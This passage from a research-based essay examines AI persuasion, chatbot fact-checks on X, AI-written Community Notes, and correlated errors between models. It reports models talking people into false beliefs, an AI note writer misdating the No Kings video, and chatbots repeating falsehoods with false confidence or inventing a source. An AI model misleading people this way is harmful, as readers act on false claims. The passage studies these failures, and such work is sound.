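If a chatbot talks someone into a false belief and nobody corrects it, much of the effect may fade within a year. But by then the person may have acted on the belief, for example by voting or turning down a vaccine. They may also have talked to the same chatbot many more times, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or strengthen it.

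A human correction might fade just as fast, or faster. But the contests measured opinions about policy, and corrections of factual beliefs can last longer, as DebunkBot's did. A person who learns why heated steel gives way may remember the reason, but after a stranger nudges them towards a policy, they go back to hearing the usual arguments about it from everyone else.

### What strangers in a text chat leave out

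The human persuaders in the contests were anonymous strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between friends, or from doctors to patients, can be unusually effective because of the existing relationship. The AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom the reader knows and trusts.

A known person is also accountable. If the neighbour works at the pool and says that she was there when the council's letter arrived, she is giving first-hand testimony, which a chatbot can't do. If it turns out to be untrue, she will look foolish and the woman can confront her. In the anonymous chats, nobody could check a persuader's claim to experience or hold them to account for a false one. We can't tell from the contests how much difference this makes. Accountable people can still be wrong, and a trusted neighbour with a mistaken theory about the pool could do more harm than a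 stranger.

Typing may have held people back as well. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, less than a quarter of normal speaking speed. If the neighbour spoke her 1,850 words instead of typing them, she would need about 12 minutes rather than 54. A model that talked aloud would lose most of its speed advantage, because nobody can follow 294 spoken words a second.

Still, humans might not do much better by speaking instead of writing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. They don't rule out that face-to-face meetings are different.

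In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, for which their firm had already raised more than £800,000. The canvassers are perhaps the clearest case of people working outside their usual setting, since half of them had held at least about 10,000 conversations for various causes, presumably mostly in person. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

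Linch considers these set-ups quite contrived and notes that a decision about a fraction of a pound may not predict real donations well. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and changing what a whole society talks about. His main reason is that he sees fewer signs of AI's influence in the world than the experiments would suggest. But the experiments are the better guide for a single argument in a chat window, which is the setting for most misleading outputs.

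### A person replying to a model's falsehood

In all these contests, participants heard only one side of an issue in each conversation, so the results show how persuasive a person and a model each are when the other is absent. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a human can correct people after a model has misled them.

The 5.6-point gap between a model, which moves people 12.9 points, and a person, who moves them 7.3, is not a safe estimate of the damage a human corrector would leave in place. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), belief fell further when a model corrected fresh bunking than when it debunked a theory from scratch. The notice that came with the correction may explain part of the difference, but a belief that a model has just created may also be easier to reduce than one that people already held. If so,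 a human corrector might undo more of the damage than the gap suggests.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports the closest experiments with people. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI model's verdict on each one. Some also saw another person's verdict, which made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also more likely to ignore it when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly. The pattern was the same when the second opinion supposedly came from another AI model.

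This kind of second opinion came without reasons, so it was closer to a bare label than to a rebuttal. People learned that somebody disagreed with the AI, but could not tell from that alone who was right. They became more sceptical in general, like the readers in the pool example who saw a reply that only made them distrustful.

In a further experiment with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed wrong AI advice less often without rejecting more of the right advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful to begin with. Everyone in these experiments could settle the matter by rereading the film review, whereas the woman who asked about the pool has only the conflicting claims of the chatbot and her neighbour.

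## Chatbots and AI-written notes as public fact-checkers on X

Researchers paid people to listen in the persuasion contests, but an automated correction on the social network X, formerly Twitter, has to compete with everything else on the screen. Two kinds of automated correction already appear there on a large scale. Users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. AI programs also write Community Notes, short notes with sources that X attaches to a post once volunteer raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Most of the posts being checked presumably come from people, but a false answer copied from a chatbot would go through the same systems.

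### Asking a chatbot under a post

Grok, the chatbot that X built into its site in March 2025, replies in public to users who tag it. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

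People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots, including the one Republicans preferred, were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the bots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. Humans also disagree about many posts, so the fairest standard for the bots is how often human fact-checkers agree with each other.

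| Whose verdicts | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

On the 100 posts used for comparison with humans, the bots fell 6 to 10 points short of the human standard. The first row covers all the posts that both bots rated. In 13.6 percent of them, one bot called a claim true and the other called it false, and in another third the bots disagreed more mildly.

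The gap between bots and humans may have been temporary. Versions of Grok available directly to developers agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a revised version of the research, covering 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. But this is a low standard. When professionals disagree this often, many of the posts are probably too vague or opinionated for a clear verdict, and a bot that answers "true" or "false" within minutes can make them look simpler than they are.

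### Belief, party and the name of the bot

Renault and colleagues also tested how the answers affect readers in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. However, participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

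This fits the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, although they had to create the impression that ChatGPT was biased. Grok already has a political reputation because its developer has presented it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots.

Bots without famous names can also lean left or right. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, built two fact-checking bots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian, and had instructions to convey left-leaning principles. The other searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and had instructions to convey right-leaning principles. Both also had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. In two experiments, a total of 705 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point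 scale, then rated each headline again after asking a bot about it.

When the bot's verdict was correct, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second, while trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 and 0.85. The bot reduced trust in false headlines just as much when it seemed to oppose the participant's politics. Its apparent politics made a difference only in the first experiment, and only for true headlines that favoured the other side, which gained less trust when the bot seemed to favour that side too. Incorrect verdicts shifted trust in the wrong direction.

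The two bots may have been too similar to provide a harder test. They labelled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, partly because both could draw on the same fact-checking sites, so readers usually got the same verdict from either. No control group rated the headlines twice without talking to a bot, so some of the change could have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Still, the results suggest that people will accept a correction from a source whose politics they dislike, at least when they have to read it.

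Users on X can choose which bot to ask. When participants in the second experiment could choose their bot, 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The Republicans who ask Grok and the Democrats who ask Perplexity seem to be choosing in the same way. This does little harm while the bots mostly agree, but if their verdicts diverged, each side could ask a bot that confirmed what it already believed.

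### Few people see the answers

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first twelve weeks on X. Grok usually replied within three minutes, but X displayed the median reply only 44 times, and it received no likes, reposts or replies. About three quarters of users in the sample had asked Grok only once. Its answers seem to help mainly the person who asked, who already had doubts or at least wanted to know more.

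People who believed a post without question are less likely to find Grok's answer, which may be far down the thread. A Community Note appears directly beneath the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it, but it appears late. Among posts that people asked Grok about, the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post, while people who wanted to verify a post typically asked Grok after six hours.

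### The rule that rewards agreement across camps

Anyone who has joined the Community Notes programme can propose a note, and other volunteers rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't just average these ratings, because a large group of like-minded raters could then push through any note that suited them. Its algorithm uses past ratings to estimate a viewpoint for each rater, a number that closely follows left-right politics. It then looks for the values that best fit the following equation:

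rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for support that comes from only one camp. The remainder is the note's helpfulness score, which is roughly how a rater halfway between the camps would judge the note. X displays the note if the score passes a threshold.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes. For simplicity, the baseline and the raters' generosity are zero.

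| Invented ratings | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Simple average | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that one side loves | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Note that both sides like | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The first note would win a simple vote because most of the raters lean left. Under X's rule the second note wins.

The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so a note needs many ratings to score well. This stops a handful of enthusiastic raters from getting a note displayed, but a good note may stay hidden because too few people have rated it.

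### The first field trial of an AI note writer

X began accepting notes from AI programs in September 2025, labeling them as AI-written and rating them under the same system as human-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, a version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then determined whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for about 36 percent of posts, mostly because they didn't seem misleading.

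The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed on X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Judged unhelpful by the algorithm | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Individual raters preferred the AI notes. Politically neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a 0-to-1 scale, and left-leaning raters did nearly the same. Among right-leaning raters, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01. The advantage was also modest when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post. The two ratings were equal in 71 percent of these comparisons, and in the rest the AI note was rated higher 54 percent of the time.

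X displayed fewer AI notes partly because they arrived late. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI note, and early notes have more time to collect ratings.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). A slightly larger share of them would also have been displayed (2.4 against 1.9 percent), but chance could explain that difference. Lateness therefore accounts for much of the AI writer's disadvantage, but the trial doesn't establish that its notes would be displayed more often than human notes if both were posted at the same time.

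R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, seems to show the opposite result, but part of the AI writers' lead comes from the posts they are given. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, and X displays human notes on such posts more often too (18.0 percent of them in Li and Bakker's trial). About 18 percent of the human notes in R Street's analysis also said that a post was not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Without them, the human figure would be about 10.8 percent.

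### From a trial to half of all notes

AI writers' share of the notes on X grew quickly. The newsletter Indicator reported that they wrote an average of 11 percent of displayed notes in December 2025. It later reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

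X's team describes its AI note writer in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). One model predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and several filters discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After publication, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

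Every new AI writer must pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, including whether the links work. After that, its daily note limit depends on its success rate, which is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

In June 2026, X's AI writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones, though its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings. It also avoided the delay that held back Li and Bakker's writer. X now gives AI writers with a good record access to posts that far fewer users have questioned, some of them within nine minutes of publication. When others also proposed notes on a post, X's writer was first 60 percent of the time.

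AI-written notes mostly add to what people write. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no note proposed by a person, and 30 percent had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues say that human notes do well on subjects that change quickly or need nuanced knowledge. Li and Bakker's AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Recognising a fake video often takes special tools that the AI writer didn't have.

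Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some of X's Community Notes. Volunteers can rate these drafts and suggest changes, after which Grok may write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The notes improved with feedback, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed them less often than notes written entirely by people or entirely by AI, largely because too few volunteers took part.

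### What helpfulness ratings do not measure

A high helpfulness score means that people with different politics liked a note. They may like it because it is true, but few volunteers can check every source. A neutral tone and a link to Reuters also make a false note look good. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters praised the AI notes for their sources and unbiased language. But among people who had reservations about a note, similar shares marked the AI notes (24.0 percent) and the human notes (22.6 percent) "incorrect".

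The best evidence that displayed notes are accurate predates AI note writers. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97 percent were entirely accurate. X has since trained a version of Grok on what raters found helpful, and it rewards every AI writer for notes that raters like. If raters can be swayed by something other than accuracy, the training and rewards may encourage that too, so the 2024 study can't show whether today's notes are as accurate.

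The rule can also hide correct notes. If one camp refuses to accept a fact, the algorithm will treat an accurate note about it as one-sided. R Street found that X displayed only 5.7 percent of human-written notes on political subjects and 15.8 percent of AI-written ones.

Ratings also don't measure whether a note changes readers' minds. A volunteer who rates a note as helpful may have already known that the post was false, and X doesn't ask the people who believed it whether they still do. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. That drop is valuable because fewer people see the false claim, but someone can stop sharing a claim out of embarrassment and still believe it.

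Raters also penalise notes they consider pointless. Among raters with reservations, an average of 36.6 percent said the AI note was not needed, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes. The AI writer often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally, and a note on such a post can be accurate without correcting any false belief.

### The No Kings video

In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests against President Trump. A proposed Community Note said the video was from 2017. The note was wrong, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and the BBC confirmed that the video showed the October protest.

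An AI writer with the randomly generated name Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the note. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that it had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than twice as many as anyone else. CJR attributes the false date to this note and reports no answer from Grok, so the incident is evidence about AI-written notes but doesn't show how the chatbot handled the video.

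X's rule worked as intended, since raters never approved the note and only some users could see it. But at least one of those users took screenshots, which spread across X and prompted Senator Ted Cruz to write a post that he later deleted. People accused MSNBC of manipulation. A reader who saw only the screenshot could easily have thought that raters from different camps had approved the note.

Such cases seem to be rare. A NewsGuard editor told CJR that she couldn't remember an earlier case of a false claim spreading from a screenshot of a note that volunteers had not finished rating. CJR also found AI notes that assumed Trump was no longer president, but volunteers kept those mistakes from reaching the public. Still, people have more chances to share a bad draft when AI writers produce more of them.

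The bot eventually corrected itself, posting a screenshot of its own note and saying the video was from 2025. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood, so it was probably good that the bot issued this one itself. But the correction could not change the copies already circulating, and nobody seems to have measured how many people saw both a copy and the correction.

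### Whether Grok discourages people from writing notes

If users can get an answer from Grok in minutes, they may stop writing notes or asking for them. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Indicator reports that they found declines in requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings in the three months after the launch, all larger than chance would explain.

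The projection can't exclude other causes, and Indicator's reporting suggests the programme was slowly declining anyway. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok arrived. They suspect chatbots partly replace notes but say their data don't prove it. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to get a helpful note. However, a comparison between posts would miss the effect of volunteers quitting the programme altogether, since that would reduce notes on every kind of post.

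Unlike Grok's replies, AI note writers don't seem to have driven people away in their first months. R Street found that people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes, counting those by people and those by AI, rose 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

A fall in the number of ratings would do more damage than a fall in the number of notes, because AI can replace note writers, but X relies on people's ratings to decide which notes to display. Most notes already get too few ratings for a decision. AI also depends, less visibly, on journalists and fact-checkers. AI notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and Snopes, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Grok answered one question about fake images correctly only after the charity had published an article on it.

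### Many of the posts people doubt are true

Wack and Warren's October 2026 study looks at what people want to verify. They took a random tenth of the public requests in January and February 2026 that asked Grok things like "is this true?", 47,899 in all, and looked up what Community Notes had done about the same posts. After they removed deleted posts and replies, 29,294 posts remained.

Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these posts and called 51.4 percent of them true. People who asked were therefore about as likely to be questioning a true post as a false one. Some were just mocking the post's author, but excluding insincere requests raised the share called true only to 53.2 percent.

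The figure depends on Grok's own judgement. As a check, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model. When it reached a verdict, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" answers and 80 percent of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6 percent in the study by Renault and colleagues, but they leave out posts on which either model gave an unclear answer. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement also overstates how often Grok is right.

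Only 3.3 percent of the posts had a displayed note. Grok answered about thirty questions for every post with a note, usually within a minute. The notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok.

Community Notes cannot help with true posts that people doubt, because X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked them as helpful more often (60.6 percent of ratings) than notes that called a post misleading (50.0 percent). This could reduce discernment, because readers who see only warnings may also become more suspicious of true posts.

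Grok can confirm a post that a reader doubts, which makes it the more balanced of the two systems. But it gives readers little evidence for checking its verdicts. Only 30 percent of its answers in the sample named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

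## When the automated fact-check is wrong

An experiment with an early version of ChatGPT suggests that a few wrong verdicts from an automated fact-checker can cancel out the benefit of many correct ones.

### A checker that caught most falsehoods and still didn't help

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, and some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The rest could press a button to see ChatGPT's fact-check.

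ChatGPT did well on the false headlines and badly on the true ones.

| | ChatGPT called it true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT called it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90 percent of the falsehoods, but its fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points.

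Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Averaged over all 20 true and all 20 false headlines, these shifts come to about 2.6 and 0.9 points, which together account for most of the 4.5-point drop.

The 18 correct warnings had no detectable effect on belief. Human fact-checks also did little to reduce belief in false headlines. They worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points. Participants probably doubted many of the false headlines already, so they had more to gain from learning which headlines were true. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines.

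It is less obvious why an unsure verdict made people believe a false headline more. Perhaps they expected a fact-checker to reject anything false, and took its uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. But there were only two such headlines, so the effect may have come from something peculiar to them.

Distrust of ChatGPT may explain part of the gap between its fact-checks and human ones. People who saw ChatGPT's answers knew where they came from, while those who saw human fact-checks knew only that they would see fact-checking information. However, most experiments on source labels found fairly small effects.

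Letting people choose whether to open ChatGPT's answer barely changed how well they told true headlines from false ones. Among people given this choice, those who opened the answer were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines ChatGPT had correctly identified as false than those who left it closed. The answers may not have caused this difference, since people may have checked mostly the headlines they were already inclined to believe.

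### Missed falsehoods and false alarms

A checker can fail by missing a false claim or by calling a true one false, which is a false alarm. The harm from false alarms depends on how many of the claims are true.

Suppose a checker reviews 100 claims in a news feed and puts a warning on those it classifies as false. Each warning lowers readers' belief in the claim by 10 points, and belief in the other claims doesn't change. One checker, like ChatGPT in the experiment, misses 10 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 20 percent of true ones. A more cautious checker misses 30 percent of false claims but wrongly flags only 5 percent of true ones. The net effect of each checker is the total drop in belief in false claims minus the total drop in belief in true claims.

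| Invented example: false claims among the 100 | Eager checker: correct and wrong warnings | Eager checker: net effect | Cautious checker: correct and wrong warnings | Cautious checker: net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 and 10 | +350 | 35 and 2.5 | +325 |
| 20 | 18 and 16 | +20 | 14 and 4 | +100 |
| 10 | 9 and 18 | −90 | 7 and 4.5 | +25 |

When half the claims are false, the eager checker does slightly better than the cautious one. When only 10 in 100 are false, two thirds of the eager checker's warnings are wrong and readers would be better off without it. It helps readers only when more than about 18 claims in 100 are false, compared with about 7 for the cautious checker.

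Discernment doesn't capture this problem, because it gives true and false claims equal weight however many there are of each. The eager checker therefore improves discernment by 7 points in every row. Experiments in which half the headlines are false are of little use for judging a checker that labels everything in a mostly accurate feed. They are more useful for judging a chatbot that answers only when asked, since Wack and Warren found that about half the posts people asked Grok about were true.

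The example also favors the checker by assuming that every warning has the same effect. If readers already doubt most falsehoods, a correct warning might lower belief by only 3 points, while a false alarm still lowers it by 10. The eager checker would then do harm if fewer than 43 of the 100 claims were false. This is closer to what happened with ChatGPT's headlines.

The result changes again if the checker also labels all the remaining claims true. Suppose this raises belief in each of them by 10 points. With 10 false claims, the eager checker now wrongly boosts belief in the one falsehood it misses, but it also boosts belief in 72 true claims, so its net effect goes from −90 to +620. A missed falsehood does more damage than before, because readers get a false assurance instead of silence. But in a mostly accurate feed, a checker that also confirms claims and is usually right may be far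 more useful than one that only issues warnings.

### How accurate the checkers are now

Members of the same team later tested 15 newer models on a harder task in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Each model received 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines how many of the claims with that rating a model finds and how often the model is right when it gives that rating, then averages the results over all six ratings.

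Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Versions that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited anything.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also describes a test in which researchers built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few that best matched the claim. Scores rose by 233 percent on average. The best result was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

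This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the top three 96 percent of the time. The models mostly just had to recognise the claim and copy the verdict. Copying verdicts is still useful against old rumours, which people and chatbots repeat for years, but it would not help with a claim that nobody has checked, such as the one about legionella in the pool.

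The low scores without help may also understate the models' ability. A model that calls a claim "half true" when PolitiFact calls it "mostly true" gets no credit, and human fact-checkers often disagree with each other. All 15 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and companies have released much stronger ones since.

More recent chatbots did better on a simpler task in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR. NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six popular chatbots, all able to search the web, on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In mid-July 2026, researchers asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, for example, all six rejected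 the premise.

NPR reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time on average and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start and then reached the right conclusion. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the first few lines would have been misled.

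But every story in the test was false, so it measured how often chatbots missed falsehoods and not how often they flagged true stories as false. A chatbot that called everything propaganda would have scored 100 percent. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* has the same limitation. It reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53 percent of the time.

NewsGuard's earlier audits show how quickly the type of failure can change. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the time in August 2024 but never declined a year later, after they had gained web search. They debunked more falsehoods than before, but they also repeated falsehoods in 35 percent of answers, up from 18 percent. In some cases where they would previously have declined to answer, they now gave false assurance, which was the more damaging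 kind of miss in the example.

Publishing a fact-check doesn't always stop models from repeating the false claim. In August 2026 Full Fact reported that several models had given its staff misinformation about fake images and false rumours, both before and after the charity had written about them. The curated database worked so well partly because it supplied the model with the right article, whereas a chatbot searching the web has to find that article and use it instead of the sources that spread the rumour.

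For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact then turned to more ordinary questions, asking leading chatbots the same 22 every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. The mistakes were mostly about facts that had changed. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Several chatbots gave that year on some days and 2022 on others.

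Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, considers the tone the real problem, because right and wrong answers sounded equally confident. Someone who used one of these chatbots to check another's answer could get a correct verdict one day and a wrong one the next, and couldn't tell from the wording which was correct.

### Why a second model often makes the same mistake

Using a different model to check the output works less well if both models tend to make mistakes on the same claims.

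Suppose two models each give a wrong verdict on 10 percent of claims, and every verdict is either "true" or "false". If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on 10 percent of 10 percent, or 10 claims in 1,000. If their mistakes are correlated, the share on which both are wrong is

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

where e is the error rate of each model and r is the correlation between their errors. With e = 0.1 and r = 0.39, this comes to 0.01 + 0.035, or about 45 claims in 1,000.

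| Correlation between errors | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Chance that a shared verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 810 | 180 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | 829 | 142 | 29 | 3.4% |
| 0.39 | 845 | 110 | 45 | 5.1% |

If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would expose 90 of the first model's 100 mistakes by disagreeing with it. At a correlation of 0.39, it exposes only 55. When the models agree, the chance of error falls from 10 to about 5 percent, which is much less reassuring than the reader might think. When they disagree, she knows only that one of them is wrong.

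The two correlations in the table were measured in real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like judging whether evidence supports a claim. The average correlation between their errors, r, was 0.39. Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent votes by dividing the number of models, k, by 1 + (k − 1) × r. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models at the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

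Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and deliberately included many sentence pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore have been defensible readings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent models. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

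Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger sample. They compared 71 models on 14,042 four-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it tended to mark their shared mistakes as correct.

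A majority vote can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

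Human forecasters' errors seem to be more independent of each other than language models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasts differ from fact-checks because nobody knows the answer yet, so this figure isn't directly comparable to those in the table above. But the gap supports the idea that a person may catch mistakes that a second model would share.

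The most direct test of fact-checking is in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models 300 real claims, each with a fixed set of evidence passages. A single small model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, reached the correct verdict on 186. The researchers then added a procedure in which two roles quoted evidence for and against the claim, a program checked the quotations, and an auditor judged what each one proved. When this procedure could overrule the single model, the total rose to 195. Asking the single model five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196. Both methods used at least about five times as much text as a single call.

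The researchers also replaced the auditor with Google's Gemma 4, a model from a different company. The change did not make the procedure's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the single model's. In an earlier run with one model in every role, the procedure had given 22 wrong verdicts, all on claims that the single model also got wrong. These were fairly small models with their reasoning switched off, so stronger models might benefit more from an audit. But they would also be likely to share more errors, if the pattern that Kim and Hossain found holds here.

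None of the roles could look anything up, which may be the main reason the audit added so little. Two models that read the same passages or learned from similar text can be wrong for similar reasons. Web search helps only if it finds better information. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, one of the researchers who studied requests to Grok, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Two chatbots searching for the same new rumour may find the same false articles.

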